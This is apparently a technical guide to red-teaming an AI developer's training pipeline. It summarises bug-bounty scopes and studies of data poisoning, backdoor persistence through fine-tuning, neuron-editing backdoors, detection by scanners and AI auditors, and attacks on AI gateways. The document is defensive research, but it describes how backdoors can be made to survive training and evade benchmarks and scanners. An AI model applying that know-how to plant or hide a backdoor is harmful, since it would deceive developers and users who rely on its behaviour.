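| Data | Data store and intake checks: developer | In bounds | Marked records sent to a replica |
| Data | Preparation and labelling systems: data vendor or labelling firm | In bounds with written consent | Altered copies of past deliveries, sent to the developer's own checks |
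| Data | Web pages and encyclopedias: the public | Out of bounds | Altered copy of already downloaded pages, kept offline |
| Development | Training code and checkpoints: developer | In bounds | Changes to copies in a replica |
| Development | Resources in a rented cloud account: the customer who rents it | In bounds with the customer's written consent, under the provider's rules | Separate account that holds only the replica |
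| Development | Underlying cloud infrastructure: cloud provider | Out of bounds | Check of the customer's own settings, or a tabletop exercise about a break-in at the provider |
| Development | Public package stores: their operators, the maintainers and everyone who installs from them | Out of bounds | Altered package in a private store |
| Deployment | Release process and servers: developer | In bounds | Attempt to swap the model on a staging copy |
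| Deployment | Model registry: the company that runs it | In bounds with written consent | Private registry with similar settings |
| Maintenance | Monitoring and updates: developer | In bounds | Simulated tampering and a faulty update on a staging copy |
| Retirement | Backups and old accounts: developer | In bounds | Search for dummy records after deletion |
| Retirement | Copies of data that suppliers kept: supplier | In bounds with written consent | Written confirmation of deletion |

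### What bug bounties permit

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Since the company has to tell them what they may attack, the bounty's rules amount to a public scope statement.

OpenAI has two public programmes. It launched one, for safety and abuse, on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026). The other, for conventional security, is older, and the OpenAI rules cited here date from July 2024. Anthropic's bounty policy dates from 7 May 2026, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from 14 February 2025.

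Google started a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Particle News' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* summarise it. The programme extends an earlier one, for which Google (2023) set out criteria on AI. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, cover its cloud products separately. Microsoft's testing rules, as of July 2026, bind both customers and bounty researchers. Separate terms set out which reports earn money.

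| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | March 2026: "jailbreaks are out of scope for this program" | May 2026: "out of scope" | 2023: excludes making a product "generate violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session" | July 2026: encourages "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt" |
| Training data | July 2024: may reward academic research on its disclosure "in some very limited cases" | May 2026: no mention by name, but researchers must avoid accessing stored data | 2023: a separate category for recovering sensitive examples word for word | July 2026: prohibits "Extracting training data" |
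| Poisoning | March 2026: no mention | May 2026: no mention, but excludes "Dependency hijacking" and "Compromises involving an insider" | October 2025: accepts lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | July 2026: no mention, but prohibits interacting with other people's storage accounts |
| Model theft | March 2026: accepts flaws that expose "proprietary information" | May 2026: no mention | October 2025: accepts it, with rewards of up to $5,000 | July 2026: prohibits extracting "model weights" |
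| Third-party systems | March 2026: tests of certain connections to outside tools must follow the third parties' terms | February 2025: excludes those of "any service provider or contractor" | March 2025: excludes some Google-branded sites | July 2026: excludes GitHub, LinkedIn and Activision Blizzard |

"Out of scope" sometimes means just that the company won't pay for a report. Anthropic pays nothing for jailbreaks under its public bounty but asks people to report them by email. In 2024 OpenAI didn't pay for reports on model behaviour, but it promised legal protection for such research if it followed the company's rules. But tricking Anthropic's employees or contractors into giving up access breaks the rules as well as earning no reward.

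OpenAI left jailbreaks out because model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Backdoors have the same problem, since engineers can't remove one by deleting a line of code. Both companies have run closed programmes for jailbreaks that particularly concern them.

In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of harmful questions, in this case about biological threats. A developer could recruit outsiders to attack a replica of its training pipeline under similar terms.

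Google appears to reward model-theft testing that Microsoft prohibits, but the difference may be smaller in practice. Microsoft bans any use of a flaw beyond an initial proof that it exists, and Anthropic asks researchers to do no more than such a proof requires. OpenAI's 2024 rules required anyone who came across its confidential data to stop, report it and delete every copy. A researcher testing any of these three companies' systems might be able to report that a folder of weights is open to outsiders, but should not download the weights to prove it.

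The most important exclusions for pipelines cover insiders, social engineering and dependency hijacking, which means getting a developer's software to install an attacker's version of a library. These are some of the main ways to reach training data and code. Anthropic has good reason to exclude them, since an open invitation to bribe staff or publish malicious libraries would endanger other people. But the exclusions leave researchers little incentive to look for such weaknesses, so a lack of bounty reports is poor evidence that a pipeline could withstand these attacks.

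Outside researchers can find it hard to tell where a company's systems end and a third party's begin. OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of harmful flaws in connectors, which link its products to other services, and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. That offer doesn't give researchers permission to attack the connected services.

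A company's testing rules may not cover every system under its domain or every business it owns. Anthropic excludes its contractors' systems "even where under an Anthropic domain" and directs researchers to the contractors' own disclosure programmes. Microsoft owns GitHub, where many developers keep their training code, but researchers testing GitHub must follow GitHub's rules.

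## How attacks on training data are tested, and what they cost in compute

The travel insurer's red team fine-tunes its replica on the altered letters that get past the intake checks, to learn whether the resulting model would recommend paying false claims. To show that the altered letters caused any such recommendations, the team must compare that model with one trained on clean letters.

The main quantity in such a test is the poisoning rate, the share of examples that are poisoned. For the insurer, 250 altered letters in a delivery of 20,000 give a rate of 1.25%. An example can be a letter, a web page or a recording of an agent at work, and some researchers count tokens instead. Two rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same unit.

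### Measuring access without an attack

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on poisoning, most of which assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could. Some datasets, such as LAION-400M, list only the web addresses of images, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and change the images there. The team looked up every domain in ten such datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset.

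They also described an attack on datasets that copy Wikipedia at regular intervals. The copying software visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before the software copies it. Volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the edit stays in the dataset even if a volunteer removes it from the site moments later.

Carlini and colleagues showed that they could have poisoned the data, but they did not do so. They told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. The check also rejects images that have been harmlessly resized or cropped. The $60 price is from 2023, but red teams can still use the method. They count what an attacker could buy or edit, and they don't give anyone altered data.

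*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether text posted in comment sections can get into training data. The researchers also avoided live sites, because posting thousands of test comments would have affected real readers and websites. They used saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced those comments with test text and ran the pages through the software that developers use to extract and filter training data. Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed every filter.

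Multiplying the three shares gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but some sites require an account or have moderators. Graf and colleagues also used the method to rule out automated advertisements as a route, since the extraction software doesn't pick up their text and it hardly ever reaches the training data.

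Neither study had to train a model to show that an attacker could add data to a training set, but finding out how that data would affect a model takes a training run.

### A contained test, step by step

The team first decides what the attacker controls. Studies of poisoned agents published in October and November 2026 made quite different choices. (An agent is a model that can act, for example by running commands or editing files.) In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can only add documents to the pre-training data. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies the whole base model but can't see the data that the developer then trains it on.

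Microsoft's AI red team has studied attackers who enter the pipeline later. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments in which the attacker controls both the data and the method of fine-tuning, then publishes the model for others to download. An attack that works with that much control may be impossible for the insurer's imagined attacker, who has one login at a data vendor.

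Next, the team builds the replica, which needs every training stage that follows the poisoning because later stages can strengthen or weaken a backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch and turned them into agents that answer requests with commands. In their largest model, the better of two triggers succeeded on 30.2% of test prompts after pre-training and 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean data. The base model had learned the association but not yet the format in which an agent receives requests, so a team that stopped after pre-training would have badly underestimated the attack.

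The replica also has to keep the poisoned model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Syros and colleagues ran their compromised agents only in sandboxes, which are environments closed off from other systems. They didn't upload the models to public sites or test them on real users.

The team then writes the poisoned examples, records each one in its register, and picks a harmless behaviour for the backdoor to produce. Souly and colleagues used gibberish and, in further experiments, a switch from English to German. Both can be measured in a base model, which saves the compute needed for post-training, but a model may learn them more easily than a complicated behaviour. The insurer can test the behaviour it actually fears, since approving an imaginary claim inside a replica loses no money. For an agent, the team could substitute a command that only writes a line to a log.

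The team then trains at least two copies with the same settings, one on the poisoned data and one on clean data. If the clean copy also approves 5% of false claims, those approvals can't be attributed to the poisoning. The clean models in Hu and colleagues' experiments never produced the malicious command, so the researchers could attribute that behaviour to the poison.

One pair of models isn't enough, because training involves chance. Hu and colleagues trained each of their main poisoned models three times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements such as the order of the data. For their 1.7-billion-parameter model, final attack success was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another, so a team that trained only once could have reported either figure.

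The team measures the result on two matching sets of inputs, one with the trigger and one without. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, and the false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Zhan and colleagues used 100 inputs of each kind and saw no false triggering, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Souly and colleagues also tested inputs containing phrases that resembled the trigger, to see how precisely the models had learned it. In the fine-tuning and language-switching experiments, these phrases mostly did not produce the target behaviour.

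The attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once. By that measure, the better trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts at the end of training, but a single try succeeded only 50.9% of the time. For the weaker trigger, a rare string of characters, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, 32 tries would have succeeded on about 44% of them, so a small group of prompts must account for most of the successes. The team should look at what those prompts have in common.

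A test report needs more than these rates. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records, for each attack it examines, the hardware, the model's ordinary performance before and after poisoning, and whether anyone checked that the attack lasted or could be detected. It gives the amount of poison as a percentage. Testers should also give the number of poisoned examples, which matters when they try to apply the result to a larger model.

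Finally, after testing filters and later training, the team destroys the poisoned data, every checkpoint trained on it, and any copies in caches and backups, because anyone who stole a backdoored checkpoint could use it as easily as the testers can. The team keeps the measurements and the register of fingerprints. Researchers differ on how much to share. Souly and colleagues withheld code and data that might help attackers, while Hu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues published their code. A company testing its own product has little reason to publish a working method.

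### Whether filters and later training remove the effect

A developer's filters may remove poisoned pages by accident. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, general rules on matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages with inserted comments. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% survived all three stages. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, with 7.2% surviving. The filters were mostly rejecting poor web pages and barely distinguished poisoned comments from genuine ones.

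The form of the poison also affects whether an attack succeeds. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Hu and colleagues compared poison that imitated conversations with poison that described the backdoor in ordinary prose. The prose was harder to filter and also worked better. In the largest model, using the better trigger, its success rate was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. A red team that tried only the conversational kind would wrongly conclude that the pipeline was nearly safe.

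The other possible remedy is to train the model on clean data after the poisoning. The table shows how attack success changed in the three studies of agents. Hu and colleagues allowed 32 tries per prompt, so their figures can't be compared directly with the others.

| Study and model | Where the poison entered | Before clean training | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
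| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Supplied base model | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | Supplied base model | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | Supplied base model | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, better trigger | Pre-training data | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | Pre-training data | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% |
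| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion | Fine-tuning data | 94.8% | Not tested | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion | Fine-tuning data | 84.1% | Not tested | 83.8% |

In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. The researchers don't know why. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded the agents for solving tasks in which the trigger never appeared, so nothing penalised the hidden behaviour. In a variant of the test that placed the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 inputs, that change could be chance.

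An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive the developer's later training. Zhan and colleagues gave their seven-billion-parameter model extra training designed to help the backdoor persist, which raised the attack's success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. The success rate after reinforcement learning was 76%. A red team that plants only a simple backdoor and sees it fade therefore hasn't tested the developer against an attacker who prepares for later training.

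Their result for the 30-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence of a practical threat. The original model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, but the backdoored one solved 6.7%. A developer who ran the usual benchmark before adopting the backdoored model would probably have rejected it, though without knowing that anyone had tampered with it.

Syros and colleagues' figures also need care, because the attacker ran the reinforcement learning to repair damage from the poisoned fine-tuning. This training lasted only 12 steps for the smaller model and 22 for the larger. The experiment shows that an attacker can restore a model's usefulness without losing the backdoor. It is weaker evidence about whether the backdoor would survive a developer's own, much longer training.

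Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after their language-switching backdoor had reached almost perfect success, and its success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even though all the versions had worked equally well at first. A high success rate right after poisoning therefore doesn't show how long a backdoor will last.

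### Why output testing cannot clear a model

Suppose the insurer skips all this, sends 300 prompts to its finished model, and sees no bad answers. If the model misbehaved on 1% of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 4.9%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 1%, but only for prompts like the ones it tried. If none of them contained the trigger, the result is almost no evidence of whether the model has a backdoor.

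Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences of three tokens. A tester who could check a million of them a second would need about four years, and each extra token in the trigger would multiply the time by 50,000. This assumes one check per sequence, but many of the backdoors in the table would need several because they don't respond to the trigger every time.

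Testers can narrow the search for a trigger by starting with phrases that recur oddly in the training data, or with text that an attacker could plausibly get in front of the model. But the better trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments was a family of ordinary file paths that would not look suspicious to a reader, and it worked just as well on paths the model had never seen in training.

A trigger can also depend on the software around the model. Syros and colleagues trained a backdoor to activate only if a certain phrase appeared and the agent had access to a particular tool. With the tool present, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger. With the phrase but not the tool, the rate was zero in both. Testers often remove tools they don't need, as Syros and colleagues did to keep their own evaluations light. A team that removed this tool would miss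 the backdoor even if it knew the phrase.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to backdoors, and a tampered model can score higher than the original. After the attacker's repairs, Syros and colleagues' smaller model scored 35.6% on a set of command-line tasks, while the original scored 31.0%, so a customer comparing the two might prefer the compromised version.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file, which ordinary security scanners can look for, from a backdoor that the model has learned, which exists only in its weights. Even a complete search of the training data could miss a backdoor, because an attacker can create one by editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026).

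A contained poisoning test avoids the search because the testers know the trigger, but its result covers only the attack they planted.

### What the training costs

The main obstacle to these tests is often the cost of training. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights.

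The time estimates assume that each GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 300,000 seconds on one GPU, or about 83 hours. The table applies the same calculation to other runs, including the insurer's fine-tune, with an assumed model size of 8 billion parameters and 500 tokens per letter.

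| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's fine-tune: 8 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.33 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 408,000 |

The three larger runs use 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. Under that rule, a model with 70 times as many parameters also needs 70 times as much data, so it takes 4,900 times as much compute to train.

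The estimate can be checked against Hu and colleagues' records. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts 1,670 GPU-hours. The run took four and a half days on 16 GPUs, or 1,730 GPU-hours. For their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the formula predicts 250 GPU-hours, but the run took about 420, so small replicas can take noticeably more GPU-hours than expected.

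A proper test requires training several copies of a model. Three poisoned and three clean copies would take about 500 GPU-hours at 1 billion parameters, which a small company could afford. At 70 billion, they would take 2.45 million GPU-hours, or more than three months on 1,000 GPUs. By the same formula, the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch took about 175,000 GPU-hours in total, less than half the compute of a single 70-billion-parameter run. Developers are unlikely to use several times a model's training compute to test it for one kind of attack.

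Testing later stages takes far less compute. Hu and colleagues used about 100 GPU-hours for all of the four-billion-parameter model's post-training, around 6% of what its pre-training took. Syros and colleagues did each fine-tuning run on a single GPU, partly by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The insurer could fine-tune a full-size replica on all 59 of its test deliveries, one at a time, in about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost much less than the team's time.

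Resuming from a checkpoint saves most of the compute needed for pre-training. Souly and colleagues compared different amounts of poison by training for as few as 300 further steps, about 0.2% of the full run, and saw the same pattern as in the models they trained from scratch. This method leaves out the long stretch of clean training that would normally follow early poisoning, so a team that uses it has to test separately how quickly the backdoor fades.

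The formula also gives the compute needed for a blind search for three-token triggers. Reading a prompt takes only the two operations per parameter for prediction. If each attempt uses 100 tokens, checking every three-token sequence on the one-billion-parameter model would take about 17 million GPU-hours, roughly 200,000 times the compute used to train the model.

### Whether results from small replicas carry over

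Few teams have the compute to poison a full-sized pre-training run, so they have to judge a large model by small ones. Shrinking the poison along with the data can hide a vulnerability. If a team copied the 0.00016% poisoning rate from Souly and colleagues' largest model into a replica with 20 billion tokens, it would add only 19 documents of the same length. Even 100 were too few in that study, so the replica would almost certainly appear safe. If 250 documents did poison the replica, scaling up by percentage would lead the team to conclude that an attacker needed 17,500 for a run with 1.4 trillion tokens, when 250 might still be enough.

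The 250-document figure doesn't apply to every attack. At their lowest poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 short documents containing about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. The backdoor had to survive post-training and produce a working command, and it succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries each. That result is imprecise because it comes from a single run with the rare-string trigger, but the attack was much weaker than Souly and colleagues', which reliably produced gibberish with a similar amount of poisoned text.

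Syros and colleagues found a higher threshold in fine-tuning. They started with about 2,400 clean recordings of an agent at work and measured the poison as a percentage of those. At 10%, or about 240 poisoned recordings, the attack never succeeded on unfamiliar software projects. At 25% it succeeded between 32.7% and 63.4% of the time, and at 50% between 84.1% and 94.8%, depending on the model and the malicious action. They also added a clean counterpart for each poisoned recording, so at 50% the full set had 4,800 recordings, of which 1,200 were poisoned. That is a poisoning rate of 25% by the usual definition.

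The same experiments show that testing a replica can give misleading results when the test inputs are too similar to the training data. On such inputs, attack success was already at least 85.9% at the 25% setting, so a team that tested only on them would have wrongly thought the backdoor worked almost everywhere. Attack success also depended on the software around the model. With half as much poisoned data as clean data, the smaller model's backdoor succeeded 97.0% of the time in Claude Code, the coding program used to prepare the poisoned examples, but 37.3% of the time in Codex, a rival program with a different command format.

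Studies disagree about how model size affects attack success. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, final success with the better trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. If that trend continues, tests on a small replica will understate the risk to a large model. But all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the result doesn't show what happens when the data grows with the model, as it normally would.

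Graf and colleagues found the reverse after fine-tuning. They poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, the bias was about equally strong at every model size. Afterwards, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend. Their attack success rates after fine-tuning were 8%, 20% and 7%, from the smallest model to the largest, although the largest had a different design from the other two.

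These results may not conflict. Graf and colleagues' poison changed a general preference that needs no trigger, so many ordinary fine-tuning examples could have helped overwrite it. Clean training doesn't activate a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted. The two sets of models also barely overlap in size. Until someone tests both kinds of poison on the same models, a red team can't apply a standard correction for size. It would do better to test its own attack at three or more model sizes, with several seeds at each, and report the trend.

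Even a clear trend across small models may not extend to the size of the developer's model. Hu and colleagues saw no sign of attack success levelling off at 4 billion parameters, the largest size their compute budget allowed, and Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion. A developer with a 70-billion-parameter model could add one full-size test to those on small replicas by copying a checkpoint into an isolated environment and resuming training on poisoned data. Running 1% of the original training would take about 4,100 GPU-hours, less than two and a half times what Hu and colleagues used to pre-train a single 4-billion-parameter model.

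## How tools, model files and suppliers are tested

Testing the software, files and services around a training run usually takes much less compute than testing poisoned data, because the team mostly wants to know whether a check would detect a change and can often find out without training a model. The team plants a harmless marker, such as code that only writes a line to a log, in a staging copy of the pipeline. If the line appears in the log, the change got past the checks.

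The travel insurer's first engagement dealt with letters from its data vendor. A second could cover the libraries its engineers install, the base model they downloaded, the services that hold their passwords, and the tests they use to choose between models.

### Software dependencies and build systems

Most libraries depend on other libraries, so engineers run a lot of code they never chose, all of it with the training job's permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a single compromised Python package could silently change training data. An attacker who controlled one could alter the insurer's letters after they had passed every intake check.

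The usual defence is to pin each library to an exact version and record a fingerprint of the file. To test this, the red team sets up a private package store and fills it with altered libraries that write a line to a log. One has the approved version number but different contents, so the fingerprint check should reject it. Another has a higher version number, so the pinned system should ignore it. A third is a library that an approved library depends on, which tests whether the engineers pinned indirect dependencies as well.

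A matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since the engineers first recorded it, so the check would miss any earlier tampering. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore also recommends a software bill of materials (a list of every component) and a record of the dependencies behind each training run. When someone discovers a bad library, these records help staff find the models trained with it. The red team can test this by naming an ordinary library, asking the staff which models they trained with it, and comparing the answer with what the replica actually loaded.

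Some systems let developers skip the package store by bringing unreviewed code from their own machines into a production training run. The Coalition for Secure AI considers this a significant insider threat and recommends that two people review each change. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account in the replica can try to start a run from unreviewed code, approve a change from a second account, or add a line after the reviewer has approved the rest.

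An isolated training environment should limit the damage when these checks fail. To test this, the team runs its marker inside the training job and tries to reach things the job doesn't need, such as another department's files or an outside address. If nothing in the replica can reach the internet, a blocked connection is no evidence about the real job's network rules. The engineers need to copy those rules into the replica and set up a stand-in for the outside address.

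The insurer can authorize all of this on its own copies. If the team finds a real flaw in a library, it reports the flaw to the maintainers and doesn't test it on anyone else's installation.

### Model files and registries

Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. Python's pickle format allows this, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends banning it. A red team can put a pickle file containing a harmless marker in a private registry and see whether the pipeline rejects it without opening it. Scanners for malicious code also help, but customers shouldn't assume that their model has been scanned. Microsoft, for example, describes its scanning service as covering high-visibility models.

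A model file with no malicious code can still contain tampered weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the model. The AI coding agent Claude Code had found the basic idea in February.

The method uses dormant neurons, which can be suppressed with little effect on the model's predictions. Some of a neuron's weights determine when it activates, and others determine what it adds to the model's output. The method rewrites both kinds in the model's last layer, using about one neuron for each token of the desired command. The first neuron activates when the trigger is present and makes the model write the first token. Each later neuron activates after the previous token and makes the model write the next one. In the main experiments, the command only printed a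 fixed phrase, so a red team could use the same design as a marker.

In an eight-billion-parameter model, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, using 23 recorded agent sessions to set the weights. The model then predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the more than 2,000 without it. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to control, with a success rate of 51.0% using 23 recorded sessions and 83.7% using about 2,400.

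Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have exposed the edits. The original 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model attempted each task once, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

These success rates may not hold for agents in real use, because Zeng and colleagues mostly scored predictions on recorded sessions and didn't let triggered agents act freely. When one edit had to produce a command in the formats of three agent programs, it succeeded 26%, 75% and 40% of the time, depending on the program. The attacker must also be able to change the stored weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that a compromised account or storage system could provide that access, but that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

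Zeng and colleagues tested whether defenders could find the edits without the original model for comparison. They gave two AI auditors 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited ones, one at a time, with up to two hours for each.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
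| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

A flag from either auditor was good evidence of tampering. Neither auditor was much use for confirming that a model was clean, because Astra never labeled a model clean and Opus labeled 47 of the edited models clean.

The researchers also built an automatic detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights, such as those that push strongly towards a single token. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. With so few unedited checkpoints, the actual false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

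Even at the measured false-alarm rate, false alarms would be a problem for a large registry. If a registry scanned 10,000 models, ten of which had edits like these, the detector would flag about nine of the ten and about 970 clean models, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The detector might also do worse against a different attacker. All the edited checkpoints came from the same method and the same three base models, so those it was tested on were very similar to those it was trained on.

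Comparing a model with its original should work better, because fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas these edits change a few by a lot. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update. The detection rates above don't measure this method, so the insurer would have to test it.

Its red team could make the harmless edit before or after fine-tuning. If the team edits the downloaded base model, the file's fingerprint will no longer match the publisher's, and a simple check should reject it. After fine-tuning, the fingerprint can't reveal the edit because fine-tuning has already changed the file, so only a neuron-by-neuron comparison would have a chance of catching it.

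Neither check helps if the publisher's original already has a backdoor. The insurer then needs a scanner that looks for learned behaviour. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers tested one that tries to reconstruct the trigger without knowing what the backdoor does. According to AI News, it detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

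Cryptographic signatures protect files between stages. The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to sign each checkpoint and verify it before further training, because an insider could alter a recent checkpoint and then force the job to restart from it. The red team can try this in the replica by changing one weight and restarting the job, which should refuse to load the file. The team should then repeat the test on a checkpoint that has been saved but not yet signed. An insider who is allowed to sign checkpoints can still sign a tampered one. Zeng and colleagues point out that provenance shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe.

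Provenance records should also cover how the developer made the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists every processing step and the version, origin and fingerprint of each data source. It also recommends a protected record of the mixture weights, which set how much of the training data comes from each source. An attacker who changed those weights could amplify a poisoned source without altering the data. To test the manifest, the team asks an engineer who didn't work on the model to reassemble the training set from it. The team then changes one mixture weight in the replica and checks whether anything stops the run.

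All of these files should stay in a private registry. The insurer's permission doesn't cover repeating the 2023 demonstration that Zeng and colleagues describe. In that demonstration, researchers edited a model to state a falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

### Gateways and credentials

Companies that use several AI models often send their requests through a gateway, a service that holds the keys to the company's account with each provider. Anyone who takes over the gateway may get all the keys. Services that schedule training jobs or retrieve documents hold similar credentials, which may include those for the data store and the checkpoints.

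In August, Microsoft (2026) described attacks on three services of this kind. The first was a gateway running LiteLLM. The attackers probably got in by combining two known flaws, one that let logged-in users run commands and another that could let them bypass the login. They read keys and a database connection string from the running program's settings, then used the string to copy more keys. They also left themselves a way back in, removed other intruders' cryptocurrency-mining software and installed their own.

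The second service, RAGFlow, finds documents for a model to use in its answers. The attackers changed its start-up files so that it would send them any provider key that staff entered later. They did no mining there. The third, Kestra, runs automated workflows. The attackers probably bypassed its login and created their own workflow, from which they could read the settings of other containers, which are packaged programs meant to run separately on the same machine.

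Three cases don't show how common such attacks are, but the security company Wiz gathered broader evidence by running decoy systems for 90 days. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports sustained attacks on LiteLLM and several other AI services. The decoys show that attackers look for exposed services, but not how often they get into well-defended ones.

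In Microsoft's three cases, the attackers mainly wanted keys and computing power, and there is no report that they tampered with a model or its training data. The same access could still allow tampering. For example, an intruder who can create workflows in the service that prepares the insurer's data could add a step that alters the letters.

A red team tests this on a staging gateway filled with dummy keys that raise an alarm when used. The team can start out already able to run commands inside the gateway, since the insurer mostly needs to know what happens after a break-in. The testers read the program's settings, open its database and try a dummy key. Microsoft advises defenders to look for combinations of events, such as a gateway that starts a command shell, reads secrets and then contacts an unfamiliar address. The team records which alarm came first and how many keys the testers had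 collected by then.

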